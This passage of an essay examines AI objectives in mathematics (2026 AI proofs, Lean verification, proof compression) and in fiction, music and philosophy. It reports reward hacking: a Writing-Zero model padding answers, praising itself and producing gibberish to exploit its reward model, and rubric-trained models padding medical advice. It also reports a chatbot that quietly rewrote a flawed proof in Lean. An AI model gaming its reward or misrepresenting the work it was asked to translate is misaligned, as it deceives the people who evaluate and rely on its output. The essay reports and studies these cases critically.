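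Compression doesn't separate valuable mathematics from worthless mathematics either. For example, P₁ can be defined as "A and A", P₂ as "P₁ and P₁", and so on. Each definition has the same written length but doubles the unfolded length, so P₃₄₆ unfolds to more than 10^104 copies of A. This useless sequence has the same relation between depth and length as Mathlib. Compressibility may well be necessary for human mathematics, since nobody can read 10^104 symbols, but it isn't sufficient.

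### Research problems in 2026

In most of the best-known AI results of 2026, the AI did not have to choose what to prove, because mathematicians had already posed the problems. In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The questions were intermediate results that mathematicians had withheld from their own work. Barkeshli and colleagues report that AI systems solved most of them autonomously within the week. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review, so people still had to check the proofs.

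In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture is that among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof has already inspired further work.

OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and an earlier attempt at such problems had ended in embarrassment. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive credited GPT-5 with solving ten open Erdős problems, when GPT-5 had only found solutions that other people had already published. Lean would not have caught this mistake, because it accepts any correct proof, whether or not the theorem has been proved before.

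The ten results that OpenAI published in August came with Lean proofs. The tokens to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, according to the company's statement in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and afterwards the model wrote the Lean proofs. Lean therefore confirmed solutions the model had already found, whereas AlphaProof used Lean at every step of its search.

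The Lean proofs did not settle who deserved credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The mathematician Stephen Miller, one of those experts, said this pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI had claimed that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, and later changed the wording.

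### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, after giving it about 4,000 problems. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families because some contain alternative proofs or consequences of the same result. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

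The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the study of which computations are hard. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also lists a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of the primes. The new paper claims that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, while the Riemann hypothesis implies that there are none above 1/2. This paper was one of the exceptions to the fixed procedure, and people edited it to make it easier to read.

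Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) doesn't give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and one family may cover several of the problems.

*An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, people have to check the remaining 216 or so by reading. On the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, though it is hard to tell from one day of corrections how many errors remain. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the withdrawn papers belonged to a group without Lean proofs.

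Outsiders can't yet check how the model produced the results either. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who recommends treating claims that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified until other people can use the model. A Lean proof supports the theorem regardless of who wrote it, but it can't show how much help the model had.

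### When the paper and the Lean code differ

The most contested claim came in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down after a finite time. OpenAI says it can. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the solution took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, unlike most of the October results.

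OpenAI published a paper and a set of Lean files that it described as formalisations of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean files uses m + 5, which makes it a weaker statement. The two versions also reach their bounds by summing different series. A bound involving the fluid's pressure also has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof.

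Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's intermediate steps. They accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

They illustrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and told it to translate that proof into Lean code. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The chatbot wrote a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the original proof was sound.

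Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so their theorem rules out a translator that is always faithful. It doesn't establish how often a good translator makes mistakes on ordinary papers.

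How much the mismatch matters depends on what a reader wants. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can check that the final Lean statement expresses it correctly and let the kernel check the rest. Someone who wants to understand the argument, or to use one of the paper's lemmas elsewhere, still has to check the paper. A mistranslated problem could still be a good exercise in AlphaProof's training, but a proof of a mistranslated lemma doesn't show whether the original lemma is true.

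### How well the proofs are organised

Aryal used Lean to study how machine-written proofs differ from human ones. He compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from the 524 in OpenAI's library and compared them with Mathlib. He mainly measured intermediate claims, such as a ≤ c in the small theorem above.

Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s how to remove all such claims from a proof in standard systems of logic, by replacing each use of a claim with the argument for it. If an argument takes ten steps and the proof needs it twice, stating it once as a claim saves slightly fewer than ten steps, because naming the claim adds a little length. A claim used only once makes the proof slightly longer, though it may still help a reader.

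For each proof, Aryal calculated the length without any intermediate claims, the length with only the author's claims that save space, and the length if every repeated piece worth naming became a claim. Suppose these lengths are 400, 300 and 200 steps. The author has shortened the proof by a factor of 4/3, when a factor of 2 was possible. Aryal compares these factors on a logarithmic scale, so the author has achieved log₂(4/3) / log₂(2), or about 42%, of the possible compression.

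| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI | Sphere packing, by the AI system Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression realised, all proofs | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| Compression realised, proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |
| Proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% |

It is fairer to compare only proofs that don't use automation, because some tactics complete a whole calculation by themselves and write a long, repetitive record of it into the proof term, where no author can name the repeated parts. OpenAI's proofs call such tactics in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Mathlib's. Leaving those proofs out narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. OpenAI's proofs are also longer than Mathlib's, mostly because of automation.

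Aryal checked his measurements against theorems they had to satisfy. When one check failed on more than half the relevant Mathlib proofs, he traced the failure to errors in his code and corrected them. He also compared proofs of similar size, in case long proofs are harder to organise. Mathlib proofs still achieved more of the available compression in every size group from 30 steps up.

The percentages exaggerate the difference for a typical proof, because most proofs contain little repetition. His averages per proof imply that naming every repeated piece worth naming would make OpenAI's proofs about 8% shorter than they are without claims, and Mathlib's about 3% shorter. The method also counts only exact repetition, so it misses the savings from general lemmas that apply to several different cases, which are the kind mathematicians usually write.

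The choice of human proofs for comparison also matters, because Mathlib's reviewers shorten proofs before accepting them, which makes the library more polished than most human work. The human research projects are a better match for OpenAI's, but Aryal had only 11 of them, from two efforts. He also left out some theorems, mostly longer ones, because they no longer worked with his version of Lean.

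Another problem is that Aryal measured the Lean code, which can follow a different argument from the paper, as happened in the Navier–Stokes case. Some of the clutter may therefore have entered during the translation into Lean.

Lean accepts a correct proof whether it is tidy or not, so training a program only on whether Lean accepts its proofs would not reward tidiness. This would explain Aryal's results, but he didn't test it. The problem would be fairly easy to fix, because a program can measure the length of a proof exactly. Aryal cites ProofOptimizer, a system that learned to simplify proofs and more than halved their length on competition problems. Rewarding shorter proofs would still not help a program choose which theorems to prove.

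### Solving problems and understanding them

Tao expects "big mathematics", his term for large-scale collaboration between people and machines. Willison (2026) quotes a description from IEEE Spectrum in which people claim the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. If that division is right, solving problems that are already stated is only one part of research, and a system optimised for that alone could neglect the other parts.

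Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about its release also think machine-made arguments don't remove the need for human understanding. They did not endorse the results, and they want AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models that researchers can't use.

If a model had proved Fermat's last theorem in three hours, mathematicians might have got the answer without the by-products of the failed attempts, unless the proof contained ideas that people could extract and use elsewhere. So the quality of the written argument matters even when Lean has confirmed the theorem.

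It would be unfair to dismiss the solutions as puzzle-solving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, whom thezvi quotes, says that a person who proved the zeta result would receive a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. If correct, the result gives a much better estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, and a fast way to find square roots modulo a prime without random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. He still expects some people to call the solved problems trivial.

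The case for real progress on problems like these seems strong, provided the proofs hold up. But their value comes largely from earlier human work. Mathematicians had spent decades working out what would follow from the Unique Games Conjecture, so a proof of it immediately settles many other questions. A model working through a list of open problems relies on mathematicians' judgment about what matters. If it had to choose among all provable statements, it would have to judge their importance itself.

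### Scoring what is interesting

Aksenov and colleagues propose using compression to supply that judgment. One of their measures gives a high score to theorems with a short statement and an enormous proof, such as Fermat's last theorem. Another favours statements that existing definitions make much shorter, since these statements lie in areas where the definitions are useful.

Both measures have exceptions. A statement of the trillionth decimal digit of π is short, and its proof would be a huge calculation, but few people would find it interesting. Aksenov and colleagues suggest a refinement modelled on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them. A theorem would rank higher if other valuable theorems depended on it, so the digit of π would rank near the bottom. New concepts, such as the square root of minus one when it was first introduced, would also rank near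 the bottom, because nothing depends on them yet.

Other researchers have tried to get a system to learn what is worth proving through something closer to self-play. Minimo, a system from 2024, starts with only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory. A single model proposes conjectures and tries to prove them, and it learns to propose ones that are provable but difficult at its current level. AlphaZero similarly faced opponents of about the right strength by playing itself. But difficulty is only a rough guide to interest, because a long, pointless identity in arithmetic can be as hard to prove as a useful theorem.

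In 2025, George Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to discover a measure of how interesting a mathematical concept is, instead of writing one by hand. In their environment, called Fermat, a program can define concepts, make conjectures and prove theorems. A language model writes short programs that score concepts, and an evolutionary search, a little like AlphaEvolve's, keeps the programs that best help to rediscover familiar parts of elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields. Because the search selects scoring programs using known mathematics, the programs it keeps may not be good at finding new concepts.

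Barkeshli and colleagues, who name both systems among their inspirations, want an autonomous agent to select a small number of its own results as discoveries and give reasons for the choice. The agent should then add these discoveries to what it knows and keep making new ones without running out. The researchers also want independent tests of whether it chose well, including evaluation by people.

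## Can literature, music and philosophy be given a usable objective?

Mathematicians can check whether a theorem is true even when they can't tell whether it is interesting. Novelists, composers and philosophers have no such check for most of what they care about. But a reward model can learn to predict people's opinions of stories, tunes and arguments. Its score is a usable objective if it matches the opinions of good judges, and still does after a program has optimized heavily for it. Researchers have tested both conditions most thoroughly on short fiction.

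### From pairs of stories to a score

It is hard to mark a story out of ten in a way that means the same thing from one day to the next, so researchers usually show people two stories and ask which is better. The standard way to turn the answers into a reward model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Each story gets a score r, and the probability that a reader prefers story A to story B is

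P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

To train the reward model, researchers add a layer to a language model so that it outputs a single score, then run it on both stories. The loss is −log P(preferred story over the other). If the model scores the preferred story one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores it one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to raise the preferred story's score relative to the other's.

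Only differences between scores count, so the scores don't show whether the better of two stories is any good. The formula also puts all stories on one scale, which can't always represent the preferences of a group of readers. If three readers rank three stories ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities, and the best fit gives all three stories the same score.

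### How well reward models predict readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its preference data from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and others vote for the ones they like. Votes are a rough guide to quality, partly because older stories have had longer to collect them. The researchers therefore paired two stories only if the one with clearly more votes had also appeared later. They then removed pairs until longer stories won about as often as shorter ones. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent pairs for testing.

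Their best reward models agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general language models they tried as judges, agreed on 73%. Careful preparation of the data helped more than quantity. A small reward model trained on a much larger set that wasn't balanced for length levelled off at 70% and mostly chose the longer story.

The reward model did worse on new machine-written stories. For each of 40 prompts, Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and used the reward model to pick the best and worst. Readers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. The best and worst of 64 stories should be fairly easy to tell apart, so this is a weak result for a score meant to guide a search.

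Some of the gap may come from disagreement among readers, since a vote total combines many people's opinions, while the 57% is based on individual choices. If each reader independently had a 58% chance of choosing the better story, a majority of 11 readers would choose it 71% of the time. No reward model can predict individual choices perfectly when readers disagree. If a pair of stories splits readers 60 to 40, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time.

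Reward models may also rely on clues that have little to do with literary quality. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests this with 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese, chosen to be free of obvious errors and roughly similar in length. Four reward models that output only a number averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. But none of these existing models had been trained for this test, and one was designed for mathematics. Another still scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far too high to be luck.

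The highest score in that comparison, 81.8% on the English pairs, came from a reward model that writes out its reasons before choosing. Two other models that do the same scored between 50% and 63%, so writing out reasons can't be the whole explanation. In the LitBench experiments, adding reasons lowered accuracy to 72%.

Other tests give figures in between. GPT-4o, the best of the existing judges in *StoryAlign* (2026), identified the preferred story 66.3% of the time. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025) describes a reward model trained on edits to texts, with each edit treated as a sign of the editor's preference. The model reached 74% on the paper's own benchmark, and a study involving nine professional writers supported its judgments. Using it improved machine-written text, but the paper concludes that the results were still far below expert quality.

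### Training a writer on the scores

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used a reward model to train a language model with 32 billion parameters, mainly on writing tasks in Chinese. Their loop resembles AlphaZero's in some ways:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same request.
2. The program picks one of them at random as a temporary standard.
3. A judge model compares each answer with the standard, writes a critique and gives both a mark from 0 to 10.
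4. An answer that beats the standard gets a reward of +1, and the others get −1. Training makes the winning answers more likely.

The standard always comes from the current model, so it improves as the model does, just as AlphaZero's opponent did. If nearly all the answers win or nearly all lose, the program skips the request because the model would learn little from it. But here another model decides which answers win, and that model can be wrong.

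On the researchers' own test, the model's score rose from 1.23 to 3.84 after training with the judge that writes critiques. The same starting model reached only 2.83 when trained with an ordinary reward model, which outputs one number. However, the ordinary reward model predicted people's preferences better, with 64.7% accuracy on creative writing against 57.5% for the judge that writes critiques. The two versions also used different training algorithms, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole difference in scores.

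The version with the ordinary reward model had learned to exploit it. Its answers were about 45% longer and contained seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. Some of its output turned into gibberish. Even so, it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, the highest score of any model in the comparison.

Random errors in a reward model mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference for length pushes the writing model toward longer text with every update. A less accurate reward model can therefore be better to train on if its errors are less systematic, which may be what happened here.

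People noticed less improvement than the scores suggest. When Jia and colleagues applied their method to a model that had already learned from example texts, people judged the new responses better than the original model's on 47 of 166 requests, worse on 13 and about the same on 106. Compared with a version trained with the ordinary reward model, people judged them better on 28 requests, worse on 18 and the same on 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

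*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. The researchers started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations for which professional screenwriters had chosen the better one. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair in both orders and explain its choices, then trained their own judge on the explanations for the roughly 1,400 pairs where Gemini matched the screenwriters both times. Choosing at random both times would have matched on about 1,000 pairs, so Gemini was a weak guide to the screenwriters' taste. After further training, the judge matched the screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary reward model.

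They then used the judge to train a model with 72 billion parameters. In comparisons on 300 new prompts, people preferred the trained model's stories 72.4% of the time over those of the same model without this training, and 10.1% were ties. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%. This is some of the better evidence that a learned score can improve fiction, because people made the final comparisons. However, Li and colleagues work for Alibaba, as do Jia and colleagues, and both teams were testing their own systems. The stories also continued an existing plot from a supplied outline, so the model didn't have to come up with a good story itself.

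### Written rubrics

A rubric breaks the overall judgment into a list of criteria, such as whether the dialogue suits the characters. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a judge model marks each criterion, and the program divides the total by the maximum. If the scoring fails, the program awards 0.4. A story that made the scoring fail would therefore earn more than one with a valid score of 0.3. This is a minor detail, but a long enough search may well find such a story.

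A more serious problem with adding up marks is that easy criteria can make up for failing an important one. Suppose a rubric for a short story has ten equally weighted criteria, and one is that the ending follows from what the characters want. A story with an arbitrary ending can still score 0.9 by meeting the other nine, such as mentioning the weather or describing a smell.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this effect in medical advice, where doctors had written separate criteria that the training didn't use. Training on rubrics raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the doctors' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

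The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria are met. If the ten criteria for the short story formed two groups of five, the arbitrary ending would bring the score down to 0.5 instead of 0.9. The medical version also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

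Creative writing did not seem to have this problem. Two language models compared texts without a rubric, and in almost every pair they chose the rubric-trained model's text over the one from the model without rubric training. Rubrics may suit writing better than medicine, or the judging models may favor the same features that the rubrics reward. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no people judged the writing.

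Two findings give reason to take the less flattering explanation seriously. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), readers who didn't know who wrote the stories found human and machine work mostly indistinguishable in quality, but a language model scoring the same stories strongly favoured the machine-written ones. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that the researcher Christoph Heilig found that GPT models consistently rated "pseudo-literary" nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on.

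Better judges may not be enough to fix this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained model beat its starting point when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers as a whole. The judges had applied the rubric correctly, but it gave credit for covering everything and did less to penalise padding, irrelevance and factual drift. Most weak novels could probably pass a checklist too, if it listed only things that a novel should contain.

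### Training on one author's books

The most striking improvement in machine-written fiction came from a method with no reward model. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Three language models got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and details of what should happen in the new passage.

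The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into its author's prose. The training data excluded the passages the human writers were imitating.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. Their ratio of 8.16, for example, corresponds to choosing the machine passage 74% of the time, or odds of slightly less than 3 to 1. The table gives the percentage of choices that favored the machine passage. The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

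| Readers | Prompted model, style | Prompted model, quality | Fine-tuned model, style | Fine-tuned model, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference and removed many of the habits that make machine text recognizable. A detection program identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained part of the trained writers' dislike of detectable passages before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. Imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more published text. The median cost was $81 per author, which covers fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel, but not the work of turning that text into a novel.

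This is good evidence that training on human work can mark out a good region of the search space. The loss measured only how well the model predicted one author's words, and training used no reader ratings. But the choice of authors partly served as an objective, and that choice was based largely on literary prizes.

The result is also narrower than it may seem. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage from instructions that specified the events, so it only had to choose the words. A 450-word passage doesn't test whether a plot holds together. The task was also to imitate an existing author. Readers might well enjoy another passage in the style of Margaret Atwood, but this training does nothing to encourage a new style.

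General readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages. They scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, while the trained writers scored 0.41. The two groups also had opposite preferences. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out that researchers studying AI fiction often treat a group's average rating as an objective measure of quality. It grouped readers by the features of the texts they liked and found two main types, one of which consisted largely of non-experts who valued readability and varied language.

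Averaging readers' preferences can favour a story that most groups like slightly over one that a single group likes a lot. Suppose readers compare each of three stories with the same standard story. Story A is chosen by 90% of one group and 10% of another, story B by the reverse, and story C by 55% of both. If the groups are the same size, A and B each win half the time overall, so a reward model trained on the pooled choices would score C highest. A publisher would probably do better with A and B. A search could keep a separate score for each kind of reader, much as MAP-Elites keeps the best robot of each size, but its designers would first have to decide which kinds of reader to count.

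### When the verdict comes years later

All of these comparisons measure a reader's first impression. A novel may change how a person or a whole culture sees something, and the change may go unnoticed for years. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime and became a classic long after his death, so a reward model trained on its early sales would have undervalued it.

A work's long-term reputation could still serve as an objective, though a slow one. Someone could publish a thousand machine-written novels, wait 30 years, and train the program on their reputations. Publishing many at once provides more data per round, but each round must wait for the verdicts from the previous one, so a century would allow only three.

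A quicker method would be to predict the verdict. One model could be trained to predict what critics and students of literature write about a novel. People would rate how favourable real reviews and dissertations are, and a second model would be trained to predict those ratings. Running the two in sequence would give a score for a new manuscript in minutes. The delayed verdicts on older books such as *Moby-Dick* already exist, so there is no need to wait for those.

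It would be easy to overestimate how well this works, because a model that has read a great deal about *Moby-Dick* may recognise the book without being able to judge it. A fairer test would train the model only on text written before, say, 1900 and check whether it could pick out the neglected books that later readers came to admire. Even a model that passed might fail once a program searched for manuscripts that the model rates highly, as the reward models for short stories did.

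Waiting also leaves one problem unsolved. A book is often only partly responsible for an insight its readers have, and they may value the book because they associate it with that insight. Whether this happens depends on who reads it, when, and what else they have read. If the same manuscript could have become a classic in one course of history and disappeared in another, its reputation isn't a function of the text alone. From the text, a model could at best predict the book's average reputation across possible histories. That would still be useful, but the reply that the objective is merely slow applies only to the part of a book's reputation that its text determines.

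Mathematics has a similar delay when the result is a new concept rather than a proof that Lean can check. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discuss in an interview how checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

### Two ways to write a Bach chorale

Writing a chorale is a musical task with a much clearer standard. The top voice is a hymn tune, and the composer adds three lower voices. Johann Sebastian Bach wrote several hundred chorales, and music students still learn harmony by imitating them.

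In the 1980s, Kemal Ebcioğlu defined the space of Bach-style chorales by hand. His program, CHORAL, contained several hundred rules based on textbooks and his own study of the music. Some rules rejected candidates. For example, textbooks forbid parallel fifths, in which two voices a fifth apart both move and end up a fifth apart again. Other rules ranked the remaining options. The program built the harmony step by step, and when it found no acceptable way to continue, it went back and changed an earlier choice.

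DeepBach, which Gaëtan Hadjeres, François Pachet and Frank Nielsen published in 2017, learned its search space from Bach's chorales. Its neural networks estimate the probability of each possible note from the notes before it, after it and sounding with it. The program starts with random notes in the lower voices. It repeatedly picks one note and draws a replacement using those probabilities, so the voices gradually fit together. A user can fix any notes in advance, including the whole tune.

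CHORAL can't produce a progression that its rules forbid, even where Bach would have made an exception. DeepBach can produce almost anything, but it is unlikely to produce those progressions because they are rare in its training data. Ebcioğlu could add a rule to CHORAL when he noticed a fault, whereas DeepBach's designers would have to change its training or its examples. DeepBach also required much less musical analysis, which supports Sutton's argument about built-in knowledge, although its designers still chose how to represent notes, rhythms and the ends of phrases.

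In DeepBach's listening test, people heard short extracts and guessed whether Bach or a computer had written them. They often attributed DeepBach's harmonisations to Bach, though less often than the real ones. The test didn't include CHORAL, so it doesn't show whether DeepBach was better. It also measured resemblance to Bach rather than merit, since a listener could correctly guess that Bach didn't write an extract and still prefer it. Measuring resemblance is reasonable for chorales, because the task is to imitate a style, but it would be a strange way to judge a new piece.

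### The listener as a bottleneck

For music with no model to imitate, a listener's ratings can serve as the objective. John Biles tried this in the 1990s with GenJam, an evolutionary program that improvises jazz solos. It plays candidate phrases over a chord sequence while a person presses one key for good and another for bad. It then builds the next generation from phrases with good ratings. GenJam fits its notes to the current chord, so the representation already excludes most notes that would sound wrong.

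Listening takes time, and Biles called this the fitness bottleneck. A listener who needs ten seconds for each phrase can rate 360 an hour. At eight hours a day, they would need more than four and a half years to rate as many phrases as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days, and their taste would probably change before they finished.

Biles tried training a neural network to take over the ratings, without much success, and later removed them. That version of GenJam started with phrases by human musicians and recombined them in ways that tended to preserve their musical sense. Like Ashlock and Salge's spaces for games, this approach makes good candidates likely without a search, but it provides no way to determine which solos are best.

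Learned preferences have worked better with more listeners. For MusicRL (2024), Google researchers trained a reward model on users' choices between pairs of short pieces, then used it to adjust a program that generates music from text. Listeners preferred the adjusted program's output to the original's. The researchers also found that sound quality and match to the text explained only part of people's preferences. Music Arena, a public website launched in 2025, collects similar choices.

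Preferences between two music clips are easier to collect than preferences between two novels, because a listener can hear both clips within a minute. But these preferences reflect immediate reactions, which could be a poor guide to music that people grow to like after several hearings. A reward model could predict such reactions accurately and still be useless for finding out whether a new style, such as Schoenberg's atonal music, was worth developing.

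### What a computer can check in Gödel's proof of God

Philosophy has some parts that a computer can check as exactly as chess moves. The logician Kurt Gödel left notes for a proof that God exists, which uses the idea of a "positive" property without saying much about which properties are positive. A version by Dana Scott makes these assumptions:

- For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
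- Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is itself positive.
- A positive property is necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

The proof starts by showing that any positive property could belong to something. If nothing could have a certain positive property, that property would imply every property, because there could never be an exception. It would therefore imply its own negation, which would then be positive by the second assumption, contradicting the first. Since being God-like is positive, a God-like being is possible. The rest of the proof uses necessary existence to conclude that such a being must exist.

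In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated Dana Scott's version of Gödel's argument for the existence of God into a formal logic of possibility and necessity. Automated provers found derivations of the main steps, and a proof assistant confirmed that the argument was valid. Once someone has fixed the premises and the logic, searching for such a derivation is much like searching for a mathematical proof.

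The provers also found a contradiction in Gödel's version. It defines a thing's essence as a property that necessarily implies all the thing's other properties, but leaves out a condition Scott added, that the thing must have this property itself. Without that condition, an impossible property, such as being different from oneself, counts as an essence of everything. A thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must belong to something, and an impossible property can't belong to anything, so nothing could exist necessarily. This contradicts the proof's claims that necessary existence is a positive property and that all positive properties are possible.

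Scott's assumptions don't contradict one another, but they imply that everything true is necessarily true. Jordan Howard Sobel showed this in the 1980s, and the provers also confirmed it. Suppose it is raining in Paris. A God-like being then has the property of existing while it rains in Paris. Being God-like is that being's essence, so it implies all the being's properties, including this one. Since a God-like being exists in every possible situation, it must rain in Paris in every possible situation.

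Anyone who thinks that it might have stayed dry has to reject at least one assumption. A program can list the smallest sets of assumptions whose removal would avoid the conclusion, and it can check each set exactly. It can't check in the same way whether necessary existence is positive. Consistency is a weak test, because "God exists" and "God does not exist" are each consistent on their own. If the objective were a valid argument from consistent premises, a program could succeed by using its conclusion as its only premise.

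### Why sounding like a philosopher is not enough

Imitation would give philosophy an objective that doesn't require anyone to assess the premises. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put the same ten questions to Dennett and to the model, then asked people to tell Dennett's answer apart from four of the model's. Experts on Dennett were right much more often than the one time in five expected from guessing, but they still often chose one of the model's answers. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and people with neither background did little better than chance.

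The test was to identify Dennett's answer, not the best one. A model that imitated Dennett perfectly would reproduce his mistakes along with his insights. If someone found a decisive objection to his theory of consciousness, the imitation loss would penalise the model for accepting it unless Dennett would have accepted it too. The loss would also not reward a good argument that Dennett never thought of. The Go network trained on human games had a similar weakness, but playing it against the self-taught program could show that the self-taught one was stronger, and philosophy has no equivalent contest.

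Where there is no answer key, debate rewards whatever persuades the judge, so it may not provide a usable objective. A rubric could reward parts of good philosophical writing, such as stating an opponent's view fairly, defining terms and drawing conclusions that follow. But if the program just added up the marks, an essay could make up for missing the main objection by defining more terms. The medical experiment suggests that training would encourage that strategy, although philosophy may differ from medicine here.

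Expert opinion on whether a philosophical conclusion is true would make a poor objective. Surveys of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers have found substantial support for opposing answers to many central questions. A reward model could accurately predict how philosophers would split, but training a program on those predictions would push it towards the majority view. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with counterexamples to the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. A program that scored papers by their agreement with the prevailing view would have given it a low score.

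### Where judges agree, and when

Each subject includes questions that judges can settle quickly, questions that they settle only later, and questions on which they may never agree.

| | Judges mostly agree at once | Judges may agree later | Judges may go on disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Whether a passage is full of clichés | Whether a novel lasts | Which kinds of novel are worth reading |
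| Music | Whether a chorale has parallel fifths | Whether a new style is worth developing | Which styles a listener should prefer |
| Philosophy | Whether a formal derivation is valid | Whether an argument or distinction proves useful | Whether the premises are true |

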